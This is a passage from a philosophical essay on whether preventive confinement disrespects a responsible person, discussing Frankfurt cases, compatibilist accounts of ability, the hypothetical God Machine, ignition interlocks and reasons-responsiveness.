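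Kokko accepts the second answer. He thinks Mara's options need to be open only in a description that leaves out how she chooses between them. Once we include her reasons and how she weighs them, a single outcome should follow. This gives her control, but it also brings List's view closer to the conditional analysis, since she would have held back only if her reasons or how she weighed them had been different.

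### What a locked door takes away

Suppose the state confines Mara on Thursday. Like the swimmers whose pool has been drained, she keeps a general ability, which she has across many occasions, but loses the opportunity to use it, because an opportunity depends on the circumstances of a particular occasion.

The locked door removes Mara's opportunity to hit the man, and with it her opportunity to refrain from hitting him. It may seem strange that she loses the second, since she certainly doesn't hit him. But a man stranded on an island with no alcohol shows no self-restraint by staying sober. We normally refrain only from things we could do, or at least think we could. (Mara may still refrain from hitting a guard, so she keeps some opportunities to show self-control.)

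On a dispositional account, Mara would have the same self-control as before, because she still has the features that would make her hold back if she chose to. List's account implies a more definite loss, because if she were free on Friday she could either hit the man or walk away, and in her cell she can do neither. A compatibilist who accepts List's account can therefore say that confinement takes away alternatives that were open to her, even if determinism is true.

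Years of confinement might also damage the ability, as years without a piano would damage a pianist's playing. That would be a serious harm, but the state can lock a person up, and even damage her ability, without denying that she had it. Officials can tell Mara, without contradicting themselves, that she is able to hold back and that they are confining her because they expect her not to.

### Why the ability is not enough

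These accounts help a compatibilist defend the premise that responsible people can refrain from committing crimes. The compatibilist can also agree with Meyerson that the state denies Mara an opportunity to choose differently. A libertarian may think this opportunity is worth less than an undetermined one, but Mara still had it and the state took it away.

If anything, the compatibilist accounts make it harder to defend the further premise that the state treats Mara as someone who *cannot* refrain. The better they explain how she is able to hold back even though she is certain not to, the more easily officials can accept that she has this ability and still confine her.

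Acting on a prediction that someone won't do what they are able to do need not be disrespectful. Suppose a landlord turns away a man who could easily pay the rent because the landlord has learned that he doesn't intend to. The man can't complain that the landlord thinks he is unable to pay. Mara has a better complaint, but only because the state owes Mara her liberty unless it has a good enough reason to take it away, whereas nobody owed the man a flat.

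List makes stronger claims than most compatibilists about our ability to do otherwise, but he does not think this rules out confining dangerous people. In *Mechanical Choices*, he finds it plausible that someone who is responsible for a serious wrong and still poses a significant risk may have forfeited the right not to be interfered with to protect others, and that the interference might include imprisonment. Such a person may be as able to refrain as Mara is, but Mara has done nothing to forfeit that right.

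## Frankfurt's cases against the need for alternatives

The compatibilists discussed so far try to show that Mara could have refrained from hitting the man who humiliated her. Others doubt that this matters, because they think she could be to blame even if she could not have refrained. The English philosopher John Locke gave an early example that points this way in a 1689 passage, which Peped reprints as *Locke's analogy of the locked room*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays to talk, unaware that he could not leave. Locke thinks that he stays voluntarily, although he is not free to go. The lock does not explain why he stays, since he would have stayed just as happily if the door had been open.

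Suppose the man had promised to meet a friend elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes his staying in the room from his *deciding* to stay. It is doubtful that we should blame him for staying, since the door was locked. We can blame him for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. So Locke's story includes nothing that the man is clearly responsible for and also could not have avoided. An example that did would need something to prevent him from deciding to leave, as well as a locked door.

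### Jones and Black

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle of alternate possibilities (now usually called the principle of alternative possibilities), which says that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Incompatibilists had combined this principle with the claim that nobody could do otherwise if determinism is true, and concluded that determinism would rule out responsibility. Lewis and List resist the claim about determinism. If Frankfurt is right, a compatibilist can accept that claim and reject the principle instead.

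Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One possibility is that Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, in which case he is hardly responsible. But perhaps he would have given in to the threat, as any reasonable person would, and in fact acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks that this Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A critic can object that he could still have defied it and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. With the details that John Martin Fischer later added, it goes like this:

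1. Black wants Jones to vote for the Republican candidate, but would rather not interfere unless he has to.
2. He has secretly put a device in Jones's brain, and he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind.
3. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote for the Republican, and do so.
4. Jones, who knows nothing about this, decides for his own reasons to vote for the Republican, and does.
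5. Black never uses the device to interfere.

Jones could not have voted for the Democrat, or even decided to. Anyone who doubts this can imagine Black using another method, such as a potion or hypnosis, that they agree would remove Jones's alternatives. Yet Jones seems exactly as responsible for his vote as he would have been if Black had never existed. As Frankfurt puts it, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

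Frankfurt thinks the principle seems obvious because whatever makes an act unavoidable usually also brings it about. A hypnotist's suggestion, for example, makes someone act and also prevents them from doing anything else. But Black makes Jones's vote unavoidable without bringing it about. Frankfurt argues that if a fact plays no part in explaining why Jones voted as he did, it should not affect how we judge him for the vote.

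Frankfurt suggests a replacement principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Without the word "only", incompatibilists could say that a determined person always acts because she could not do otherwise, and is therefore never responsible. Under Frankfurt's wording, someone whose act was determined may still be responsible if she also did it because it was what she really wanted to do.

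Suppose now that Black wants the man who humiliated Mara to suffer, and has put a similar device in her brain. On Friday she hits the man out of resentment, and Black does nothing. If she later learned about the device and offered it as an excuse, few people would accept that, since she would have hit him without the device.

### Whether Jones had an alternative after all

We could save the principle by saying that Jones could, in the ordinary sense, have voted for the Democrat. He knows how to fill in a ballot paper, and the idle device has not damaged his abilities. We could then read the principle as requiring only that, leaving aside interveners like Black, people could have done otherwise.

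In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman accepts this flexible reading of "could", as he does in Algy's case, but argues that it does not save the principle. In his example, Ann's kleptomania makes her steal Cecilia's bag, and she is not responsible for the theft. In another version, Ann decides to steal the bag for her own reasons. Her kleptomania stays dormant, but it would have made her steal the bag if she had decided not to. Here she does seem responsible. We cannot tell the two cases apart by ignoring outside interference, because the kleptomania is part of Ann in both. The obvious difference is that it caused the theft only in the first. But if we need to know what caused an act before we can pick the right sense of "could", then the cause is what matters to responsibility, as Frankfurt said.

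Kaiserman also objects to List's version of "could", which depends on what the agent's psychological state leaves open. Ann's state never makes the theft inevitable, since someone might instantly cure her before she acts. By List's standard, even a kleptomaniac could have done otherwise. List might add facts about Ann's surroundings, such as that nobody nearby has a cure, but he would need a principled reason to include those facts and leave out Black.

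List prefers a different defence, that Jones has a small alternative even with Black watching. Fischer, who thinks this defence fails, calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom". Perhaps Jones could have felt an inclination to vote for the Democrat, which would have made Black intervene. But an inclination happens to a person, and it is hard to believe that Jones is responsible for his vote because he might have felt one.

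A better candidate is that Jones could have avoided voting for the Republican *on his own*. If Black had stepped in, Jones would still have voted for the Republican, but the vote would have been Black's doing. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own. Fischer replies that this alternative is not "robust" enough. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been a puppet, and it is unclear how that possibility could make him responsible for what he does on his own.

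Some defenders of the principle answer that the alternative matters only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's decision. But in that case the absence of determination makes him responsible, and the alternative is merely evidence of it. Others, including Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, argue that Jones would have refrained from making his own decision, which is a way of doing otherwise.

This reply is more attractive in Mara's case, because she seems to have had an alternative worth having. She could not have avoided hitting the man, but she could apparently have avoided the blame by starting to walk away. Black would then have taken over, which would have given her an excellent excuse. But she did not know about Black, so she could not have seen walking away as a way to escape blame. And if Black had acted on some earlier sign, before she started to do anything, she would not have had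 this alternative at all.

### The sign Black relies on

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a version of the most influential objection to Frankfurt, which concerns that earlier sign. Black has to know what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always have twitched before one kind of decision and never before the other. The objection starts from the fact that such a sign either guarantees what Jones will decide or doesn't.

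If the twitch guarantees the decision, or accompanies something that does, something has determined the decision before Jones makes it. A libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible, so the example assumes what Frankfurt needs to prove. If the twitch does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided to vote for the Democrat after Black saw the reassuring sign and relaxed. He therefore had an alternative, and a much more substantial one than a flicker. Either way, Jones is not both clearly responsible and clearly unable to do otherwise.

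Fischer supposes, for the sake of argument, that the sign guarantees the decision. He doesn't ask libertarians to agree that Jones is responsible, only that Black's presence makes no difference to whether he is. So if Jones isn't responsible, it isn't because Black took away his alternatives. But if libertarians are right, determinism had already taken them away, so adding Black to the story cannot show that losing one's alternatives makes no difference to responsibility.

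Other supporters of Frankfurt have redesigned the case so that Black does not need a sign that guarantees the decision. Alfred Mele and David Robb published a version in 1998 in which Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make him decide to vote for the Republican at a particular moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at exactly that moment. The process runs regardless of what Jones is thinking and does not affect his deliberation. When the moment comes, he makes the decision on his own.

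David Hunt's version is close to Locke's locked room, except that the barriers are in Jones's brain. Nothing determines how Jones's deliberation will go, but something has blocked every neural pathway that would have led to his deciding to vote for the Democrat. His deliberation never reaches a blocked pathway, and he decides to vote for the Republican just as he would have without the blocks.

Critics reply that if the state of Jones's brain leaves only one decision possible, that state determines the decision. The objection is serious because determinism also leaves only one future possible. Hunt's supporters can answer that the blocks do not push Jones towards anything. But a libertarian who accepts that answer must accept the very claim in dispute, that the source of a decision matters and the number of options does not.

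Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, avoids the problem more neatly. In his *Tax Evasion* case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal deduction. He is strongly inclined to claim it and could change his mind only if a moral reason occurred to him with enough force. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and he might still cheat if it did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect such a reason and make Joe choose to evade the tax. No such reason occurs to him, so the device stays idle and he cheats.

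In this case, the device would intervene if Joe thought of a moral reason to pay, but he never does. The absence of that thought does not guarantee what he will decide, because it could still occur to him at any moment until he decides. But Joe could not have decided to pay, because he would first have had to think of the moral reason, and the device would then have intervened. Philosophers call examples like this "buffer cases" because the person must pass through a zone before reaching the alternative.

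One objection is that Joe could have avoided deciding to cheat at the moment he did, because he could have been considering the moral reason instead. Hunt and Shabo (2012), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, reply to objections of this kind that responsibility does not depend on timing in that way. This seems right, since we blame Joe for cheating, not for deciding to cheat at a particular moment.

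Justin Capes makes a different objection in *Blameworthiness and Buffered Alternatives* (2016). He allows that the agent in these cases may be to blame, but argues that the agent could have done something else and that this is relevant to the blame. Much depends on whether Joe can make himself think about the moral reason. If he can, it is natural to say that he could and should have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong. If he has to wait for the thought to occur to him, he lacks that alternative, but a defender of the principle may then be less sure that he is to blame. Most people would probably blame him anyway, which makes this the best of the redesigned cases.

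### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More than fifty years after Frankfurt's article, philosophers still disagree about whether any of these cases succeeds. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, calls them "philosophical lightning rods", and Paskell (2025) returns to the buffer cases in *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*. Philosophers' views on the cases don't simply follow their views on determinism. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, writes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories "will not and should not change our minds".

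Some philosophers have turned from the cases to the reasons for believing the principle. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, starts with Krishani, who does not know that someone has drugged her coffee. The drug slows her reactions, and she cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian who runs in front of her car. She is not to blame, and the natural explanation is that she could not have done otherwise.

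Storrs-Fox then changes the story so that the drug leaves Krishani able to avoid the pedestrian but makes that ability slightly less reliable, and on this rare occasion it fails. She still seems blameless, although she *was* able to avoid him. If so, something other than inability excuses her, and Storrs-Fox suggests that in both stories she is "impelled" to act as she does. Since this would excuse her in the first story too, the principle is not needed to explain why she is blameless there. This does not refute the principle. The argument also assumes that people can have an ability on a particular occasion and still fail when they try to use it, which is plausible given that golfers miss short putts they seem able to make.

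Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, also offers a new defence of the principle, which runs roughly as follows. If something bad is a person's fault, there is something they should have done but didn't. If Henry promised to feed a cat and it starves because he didn't, he should have fed it. But if someone asks which of two things they ought to do, it can't be right to name one they are unable to do. So the cat's death is Henry's fault only if he was able to feed it.

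Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can reject the first step. Mara's conduct was wrong because she hit a man out of resentment, and we can say so without naming something else she was able to do. Van Inwagen's conclusion is also weaker than the principle Frankfurt attacked, since it requires only that the person could have acted otherwise on *some* occasion. A Frankfurt case could refute it only if Black had been watching Jones all his life.

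Even if Frankfurt's cases succeed, they do not prove that determinism and responsibility are compatible. Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can accept what the cases show. Black does nothing, whereas if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature produce everything Jones thinks and does. Perhaps Jones can be responsible without alternatives, but not if his decision is produced in that way. Neil Levy argues in *Why Frankfurt-style cases don't help (much)* that even if responsible people need no alternatives, they must have certain powers that are arguably incompatible with determinism. Compatibilists who give up the principle therefore have to say what responsibility does require, and many say it is a capacity to respond to reasons.

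### What follows for Mara

One premise of the disrespect charge is that responsible people can refrain from committing crimes. If Frankfurt is right, some responsible people cannot. Mara is responsible for hitting the man even though, with Black's device in her brain, she could not have refrained.

This weakens the charge because "the state treats her as unable to choose otherwise" sounded insulting largely because it seemed to mean "the state treats her as not responsible". Morse's remark about the wild beast relies on that connection. If a person can be responsible without being able to choose otherwise, then an official who believes that Mara cannot refrain has not yet denied that she is responsible. Whether he insults her depends on what he thinks would move her to act, not on how many options he thinks she has. If he thinks that a compulsion will make her do it, as Kansas claimed about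 Leroy Hendricks, he is denying her responsibility, and she has a serious complaint if he is wrong. But he might think that she will hit the man for reasons of her own, and that something like Black's device rules out any other result. He would then be treating her as fully responsible.

The charge has a similar problem even if Frankfurt is wrong. Chevarie-Cossette, in *Excuses and Alternatives*, distinguishes excuses, which cover particular acts, from exemptions, which cover people such as young children or those with severe dementia. He argues that a lack of alternatives could at most be an excuse. If a friend fails to call because there was no signal on the train, we excuse him, but we don't start to regard him as a child. Likewise, an official who thought that Mara could not help hitting the man on Friday would be giving her an excuse for that blow. He would not be putting her among the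 people who are not responsible for their conduct in general, which is what the charge accuses the state of doing. (An official who thought she could never control her temper would come much closer to that.)

But Frankfurt's argument does not justify the state in confining anyone, because it works only if Black does nothing. Without Black, Jones would vote the same way for the same reasons, whereas without the lock on her cell in version B, Mara would go out and hit the man. The lock is part of why she doesn't. An official who confines her is therefore more like a Black who *has* intervened, and Jones would have good reason to object to that. The comparison is not exact, since the device would change Jones's decision, while the lock leaves Mara free to decide to hit the man and only keeps her from reaching him. A restraint that stayed idle unless she chose wrongly would be more like Frankfurt's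 Black, but a prison cell confines her whatever she chooses.

Version A is more complicated, because Mara may be one of the thirty in a hundred who would not commit a serious assault. The lock prevents no assault by these people, just as Black does not change what Jones does. But it still keeps them from going home or to work for as long as the state holds them. Black does not disrupt Jones's life at all, so Jones's case gives us no reason to think that confinement does these people no wrong.

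Frankfurt's conclusion is also only about what responsibility requires. Even if blame does not require alternatives, others may have no right to take them away. Locke's man stays in the room because he wants to, and he is responsible for deciding to stay. If he later found out about the lock, he could still object that someone had imprisoned him. Like a voter whose ballot an official has filled in, he could object without claiming that anyone thought him incapable of choosing. Mara can make the same complaint about her cell, although the state, unlike whoever locked the man in, can point to someone it is protecting.

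## Restraints that act only when a person chooses wrongly

The device that Black puts in Jones's brain is a preventive restraint, because it limits what Jones can do in case he chooses badly. If the state could restrain Mara this way, she could go home, keep her job and make up her own mind about the man who humiliated her. Officials would not have to predict her choice, since they could wait for her to make it.

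### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a restraint of this kind for everyone. The God Machine is a computer that monitors people's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. It acts only to prevent very serious wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. If someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided to, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

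The machine ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. They doubt that anyone will ever build the machine, but they want to know whether people who find the idea repellent have a good reason.

Some writers agree with Frankfurt that an unused mechanism makes no difference to responsibility, so they think someone who decides to do the right thing still deserves praise for it.

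The law forbids murder but leaves people able to commit it, whereas the machine would make it impossible. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson reply that we are not free to commit serious crimes even now, and that if making them impossible is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. The first part of this reply is inadequate because, although we have no right to commit murder, each of us still decides whether to obey the law, and the machine would take away that decision.

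### The freedom to fall

John Harris, a British bioethicist, had already objected to technologies that would make people behave well. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he quotes a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God describes humans as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made it impossible for us to do wrong and still left us free. He adds that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He would rather give people moral, legal and practical reasons not to do wrong than make wrongdoing impossible.

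The remark about virtue is true of someone whose mind the machine has changed. But if Mara decides not to hit the man because it would be wrong, and the machine does nothing, the reason she holds back isn't that she has to.

Persson and Savulescu support this with a variation on Locke's locked room. Suppose the man in the room doesn't know whether the door is locked. He could get up and check, but he freely decides not to because he wants to stay. They think it would be odd if whether he stays freely depended on what he would have found.

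Harris argues that the view would refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. The view's defenders answer that the man might have a duty to stay, which he can do even though he cannot leave. The principle would be refuted only if he had a duty to leave.

Harris (2016) makes a better argument in *Moral Blindness*. Suppose the authorities secretly cancel your passport, and you never try to travel. You are still proud of the freedom you think it gives you, but you no longer have that freedom. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps enough painkillers to end her life if she needs to, and the God Machine secretly replaces them with sugar pills. She dies of her illness without ever taking them. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that neither person has lost anything.

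These examples show that an unused restraint can take away a freedom. Persson and Savulescu can accept this, since they agree that the God Machine restricts freedom. But they deny that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth much compared with the harm to the victims, or that a right to autonomy covers it. The passport example differs because travellers are normally entitled to use their passports, while nobody is entitled to commit murder.

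Harris would have to show that the freedom to fall is valuable enough to justify leaving victims unprotected if he is to defend it in cases of murder. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to him, compares this defence to the argument that God permits evil because the freedom to do evil is so valuable. Harris also thinks that people need to learn from their moral mistakes, but Persson and Savulescu answer that they could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion. It is hard to see why a stranger should die so that someone else can learn a more serious lesson.

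A restraint that is never used may be objectionable even if the option it removes is worthless. Suppose an official secretly watches a voter and will change her ballot only if she marks a candidate he opposes. She marks the one he favors, so he does nothing. Frankfurt would say that she is responsible for her vote, and he would probably be right, but she has not voted in a free election.

Sparrow makes a similar objection to the God Machine in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, using an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that a machine able to stop people from deciding to commit murder could also control their other motives, so it dominates even the people it leaves alone.

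Persson and Savulescu later suggested that an elected assembly could review the machine. But they also wanted some acts, such as killing innocent people, to stay permanently forbidden, and they wanted the machine to stop assembly members who were about to lift one of these bans. The machine would then control the people supervising it, which makes Sparrow's objection harder to answer.

### Making offences impossible

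An alcohol ignition interlock is a real device that also acts only when a person chooses wrongly. The driver breathes into it, and the car won't start if she has drunk too much. The legal scholar Michael Rich explains in *When preventing crime stunts moral growth* that American judges sometimes require convicted drunk drivers to have one in their car if they want to keep driving.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls a law requiring an interlock in every new car an "impossibility structure", meaning a government measure that aims to make a crime practically impossible for everyone, whether or not a court has found them likely to commit it. Ordinary crime prevention gives people reasons not to offend, such as a high chance of being caught, whereas an impossibility structure simply prevents the offence.

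An interlock raises fewer problems of disrespect than Mara's confinement. An interlock fitted to every car implies nothing about any particular driver, much like the airport security checks that Duff accepts. A court-ordered interlock does single out a driver, but because of something she has done. The state singles Mara out too, but not because of anything she has done.

Rich points out that nobody has a legal right to commit crimes, but he still counts losing the choice as a loss of autonomy. Such devices can also prevent lawful acts or burden innocent people, such as sober drivers who have to give a breath sample. People may also resent them. In the 1970s the American government briefly required new cars to have an interlock that stopped anyone from driving without a seatbelt, but Congress prohibited the requirement after a public outcry.

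According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich concluded that perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, which a person can commit without guilty intention. For most other offences, he thought it would threaten people's right to freedom of thought. The distinction is useful because an interlock only has to measure alcohol, but a device that prevented people from deciding to commit murder would have to monitor their thoughts.

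The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries about what happens to morality when technology replaces rules. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, use the term "technological management" for technology that controls which options people have. A rule against drunk driving gives a driver a reason to stay sober, while an interlock just stops the car. People who would have obeyed the rule because it was right lose the chance to show this, and may eventually stop thinking of it as a moral matter. Those who would have broken it go unnoticed, so nobody tries to change their minds.

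Beyleveld and Brownsword also consider people who break bad laws on principle. They quote the writer Evgeny Morozov on Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Morozov suggests that on a bus with sensors and automatic seat allocation, she would never have been sitting where the driver could ask her to move. This is a serious problem for any device that enforces the law whether or not it is just. It matters less for laws against murder. Beyleveld and Brownsword do not reject technological management altogether, but they think it should probably be a last resort where people can reasonably doubt whether a measure protects anything essential.

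### Three designs compared

The table compares confining Mara because of a prediction, fitting an interlock to her car, and secretly giving her a standby device that works like the God Machine.

| Design | Can she form the choice? | Can she carry it out? | Does she know of the restraint? | Does she earn credit for refraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement on a prediction | Yes | No, except against people inside | Yes | Hardly any, because she has no opportunity to refrain |
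| Alcohol ignition interlock | Yes | Not in that car, unless she finds a way round the device | Yes | Some, for staying sober or not looking for another car |
| Hidden standby device | She can consider it, but the device blocks or erases the decision | No | No | Yes if the device stays idle and Frankfurt is right, but none if it acts |

The hidden device seems to leave Mara with the most credit, partly because she doesn't know about it. If she knew that she could not decide to hit the man, she might not seriously consider it, and she might behave well only because trying anything else would be pointless.

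But secrecy is itself a serious objection. Mara has never heard of the device, so she can't challenge it in court as Benbrika could challenge his detention. The God Machine also couldn't stay secret if an elected assembly regularly reviewed it. Controlling the machine requires people to know about it, which weakens the argument that it leaves our deliberation unchanged.

### Sharks

The last column also depends on whether people can be responsible for *not* doing something they could not have done. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discussed this in the 1990s using a case they called "Sharks". John sees a child drowning and thinks he could easily swim out and save her, but he decides not to bother. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching her. Fischer and Ravizza thought that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible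 for failing to try.

They first concluded that we can be responsible for an act we could not have avoided, as Frankfurt's Jones is, but not for omitting something we could not have done. If that were true, Mara would not be responsible for leaving the man unharmed when a device made it impossible for her to hurt him. She could take credit only for deciding not to try.

Other philosophers objected that it matters what would have stopped John. Suppose the water is safe, but a device in his brain would have prevented him from deciding to swim. He ignores the child out of laziness, so the device never acts. He then seems responsible for failing to save her, although he could not have saved her. One explanation is that the child would have lived if he had swum out, whereas in the case with the sharks she would have died whatever he did. Fischer and Ravizza later gave up the claim that omissions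 differ from actions.

The same distinction applies to Mara. Suppose a device would freeze her arm if she tried to hit the man. It works like the sharks, because he will be unharmed whatever she decides. If she decides not to hit him, she deserves credit for the decision, but his safety does not depend on it. If the device could only change her decisions and stayed idle, he would have been hurt if she had swung at him, so she would have a better claim to credit for his being unharmed.

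So the device that could interfere with her mind might leave her with more credit than the one that could only stop her arm. Yet most people would probably prefer the second. The credit a restraint leaves someone is therefore a poor guide to how much using it respects her.

### What changes for Mara

Suppose that instead of confining the hundred people with Mara's score in version A, the state sets the God Machine to prevent serious assaults. About thirty of them would never decide to commit an assault, so the machine, unlike a cell, would never interfere with them. They could also make the decision that confinement takes away, at least if making a decision does not require being able to decide otherwise.

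This doesn't help the other seventy, or Mara in version B. If the machine works, it will change her mind, so its defenders can no longer argue that it did nothing. She loses much less of her life than she would in prison, but the interference is more intimate. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep their immoral motives. That is a drawback of the cell for someone trying to improve Mara, but it may be an advantage for someone trying to respect her, because she can still think about what she was going to do and come to regret it. Morse's complaint about the wild beast seems to apply better to a machine that changes her mind without giving her a reason.

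A device that stopped Mara's arm only once she swung her fist would be easier to defend. It would act like a police officer standing next to her, and Duff allows the police to step in once a person has embarked on a crime. Mara would have decided for herself whether to obey the law, and the state would have acted on what she did, not on a forecast. She could not reasonably say that the state had treated her as unable to choose otherwise.

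She could still object that the state was constantly watching her, that the device might stop her from defending herself, or that a later government might use it to prevent protests. If everyone had such a device, people might gradually forget that they had any reason not to hit each other besides being unable to.

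## The charge restated in terms of responsiveness to reasons

Unlike a prison cell, a device that stops Mara's arm when she swings it leaves the decision about the assault to her. This difference suggests a version of the disrespect charge that doesn't require her choice to be undetermined or an alternative to be open to her. On this version, Mara is entitled to decide whether to obey the law because she can respond to reasons, and the state wrongs her by taking over that decision.

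### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give the best-known account of this capacity in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book first published in 1998. They say that people have "guidance control" of an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A mechanism here is the way an act comes about, such as deliberation or habit.

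The hard part is deciding how responsive the mechanism has to be. If it had to make people act on every good reason, nobody who gave in to temptation would ever be to blame. If it only had to respond to some reason or other, we would have to blame a man who could stop hitting people only at the sight of a green tie. Fischer and Ravizza require "moderate" responsiveness, which *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) explains as a combination of two things:

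- Regular receptivity: across a range of situations, the person would recognise reasons to act differently, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one possible situation, the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act differently because of it.

Suppose the state leaves Mara free and she hits the man out of resentment. To apply the test, we imagine her deciding in the same way but facing different reasons. She would recognize a police officer at her side as a reason to hold back, and a child in the man's arms as another. With the officer there, she would in fact hold back. She therefore had guidance control when she hit the man. If she had counted a small fine as a reason to hold back but not a large one, her grasp of reasons would have been too erratic for guidance control.

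She can pass this test even if determinism is true, because the test is about what she would do if her situation, and therefore the past, were different.

Frankfurt's cases show why the test applies to the mechanism that actually operates. Black's device in Mara's brain would stop her from walking away, whatever reasons she had, but it stays idle and her own deliberation produces the blow. We therefore ask how that deliberation would respond to other reasons if the device did not interfere. It would respond well, so she is responsible.

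One might object that this brings back what Frankfurt rejected. He argued that a fact should not affect how we judge an act if it plays no part in explaining the act, and an officer who wasn't there plays no part in explaining the blow. A defender can answer that we imagine the officer only to learn what Mara's deliberation is like, and her deliberation does help explain the blow. Her responsiveness is a feature she has now, just as a glass is fragile even if no one drops it.

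The American philosopher Alfred Mele raises a more damaging objection, that weak reactivity is too weak a standard. He describes a man whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. The man would not go next door even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if his house caught fire. Because he would leave in a fire, he seems to count as responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. That is hard to believe of this man, and most people would want some weaker reasons to be able to move him before holding him responsible. Mara would easily meet a stricter standard, since an ordinary police officer is enough to stop her, but the standard matters a lot for people whose self-control is in doubt.

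### Leaving the response to the citizen

A further argument is needed to show that people who can respond to reasons are entitled to be left free to do so, and Duff's theory of criminal law helps to supply it. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001) and other books, he argues that a state should not use criminal law merely to threaten people. He takes up Hegel's objection that ruling people by threats is like raising a stick to a dog. In Duff's view, a decent state uses the law to tell citizens that certain acts are wrong, for reasons it expects them to understand and share. At trial, the state calls on the accused to answer for the alleged act, and punishment is meant to get offenders to face what they did.

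Each stage of this depends on the citizen's response. The state gives Mara reasons not to commit assault, and she either acts on them or doesn't. Morse starts from a similar view in his 1994 article *Culpability and Control*, which contrasts a law for moral agents who act for reasons with one that treats people as "part of the biophysical flotsam and jetsam of the universe" and responds only to how dangerous they are.

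We can now restate the charge:

1. Mara can recognise the reasons the law gives her and react to them.
2. A state that makes demands on people with this capacity, and holds them to account for what they do, owes it to them to let them respond.
3. By confining Mara because of a forecast, the state prevents her from responding.
4. The state therefore wrongs her, unless she has lost this claim or something more important outweighs it.

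The charge does not depend on whether her response would be determined, or on whether the state has a false belief about her. The official who filled in a voter's ballot correctly was in much the same position as the state.

The charge depends mostly on step 2, and one argument for that step is about fairness. The state tells Mara that it will punish her if she commits an assault, which is reasonable only if it thinks she can take this into account. If it then locks her up before she has had the chance to do so, it holds her to a standard but denies her the benefit of meeting it.

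The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave another argument in the 1960s. He valued punishing only people who could have obeyed the law, because everyone can then plan their lives knowing that they will stay free if they obey it. Under a system of forecasts, obeying the law is no longer enough to stay free. In version A, the thirty people who would never have committed an assault lose their liberty along with the other seventy, and no decision they made from then on could have prevented this.

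Hart's argument shows that people who are confined lose a valuable kind of control over their own lives. This may be a better complaint than saying that confinement insults them, which the argument does not show.

### Against other people's safety

The man Mara would hit has claims too, and he has not agreed to bear the risk of her decision. Suppose the state confined all hundred people in version A for the year. If each of the seventy would have attacked one person, this would spare seventy victims and require about seventeen months of confinement per victim spared. Courts often impose longer sentences for a serious assault, so the policy may seem worthwhile. A defender of the restated charge therefore cannot rely on adding up harms and benefits, and has to say that Mara's claim limits what the state may do to her for other people's benefit.

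That limit is plausible because we accept similar ones elsewhere. A hospital may not take a kidney from a healthy visitor, even to save a patient's life. But Mara, unlike the visitor, is a threat to the person we would be protecting. Most people think we may use force against someone who endangers others, sometimes even if the danger isn't that person's fault.

Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, thinks self-defence can justify detaining dangerous people, but says we may harm someone in self-defence only if we have no relatively harmless way to protect ourselves. Governments usually have more options than a person facing an attacker. Elzein uses this mainly against punishing people to deter others, and concedes that there may be few ways to protect the public from someone who is already dangerous. But the condition also applies to Mara's case, where the state could warn the man,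 order her to stay away from him, or post an officer nearby.

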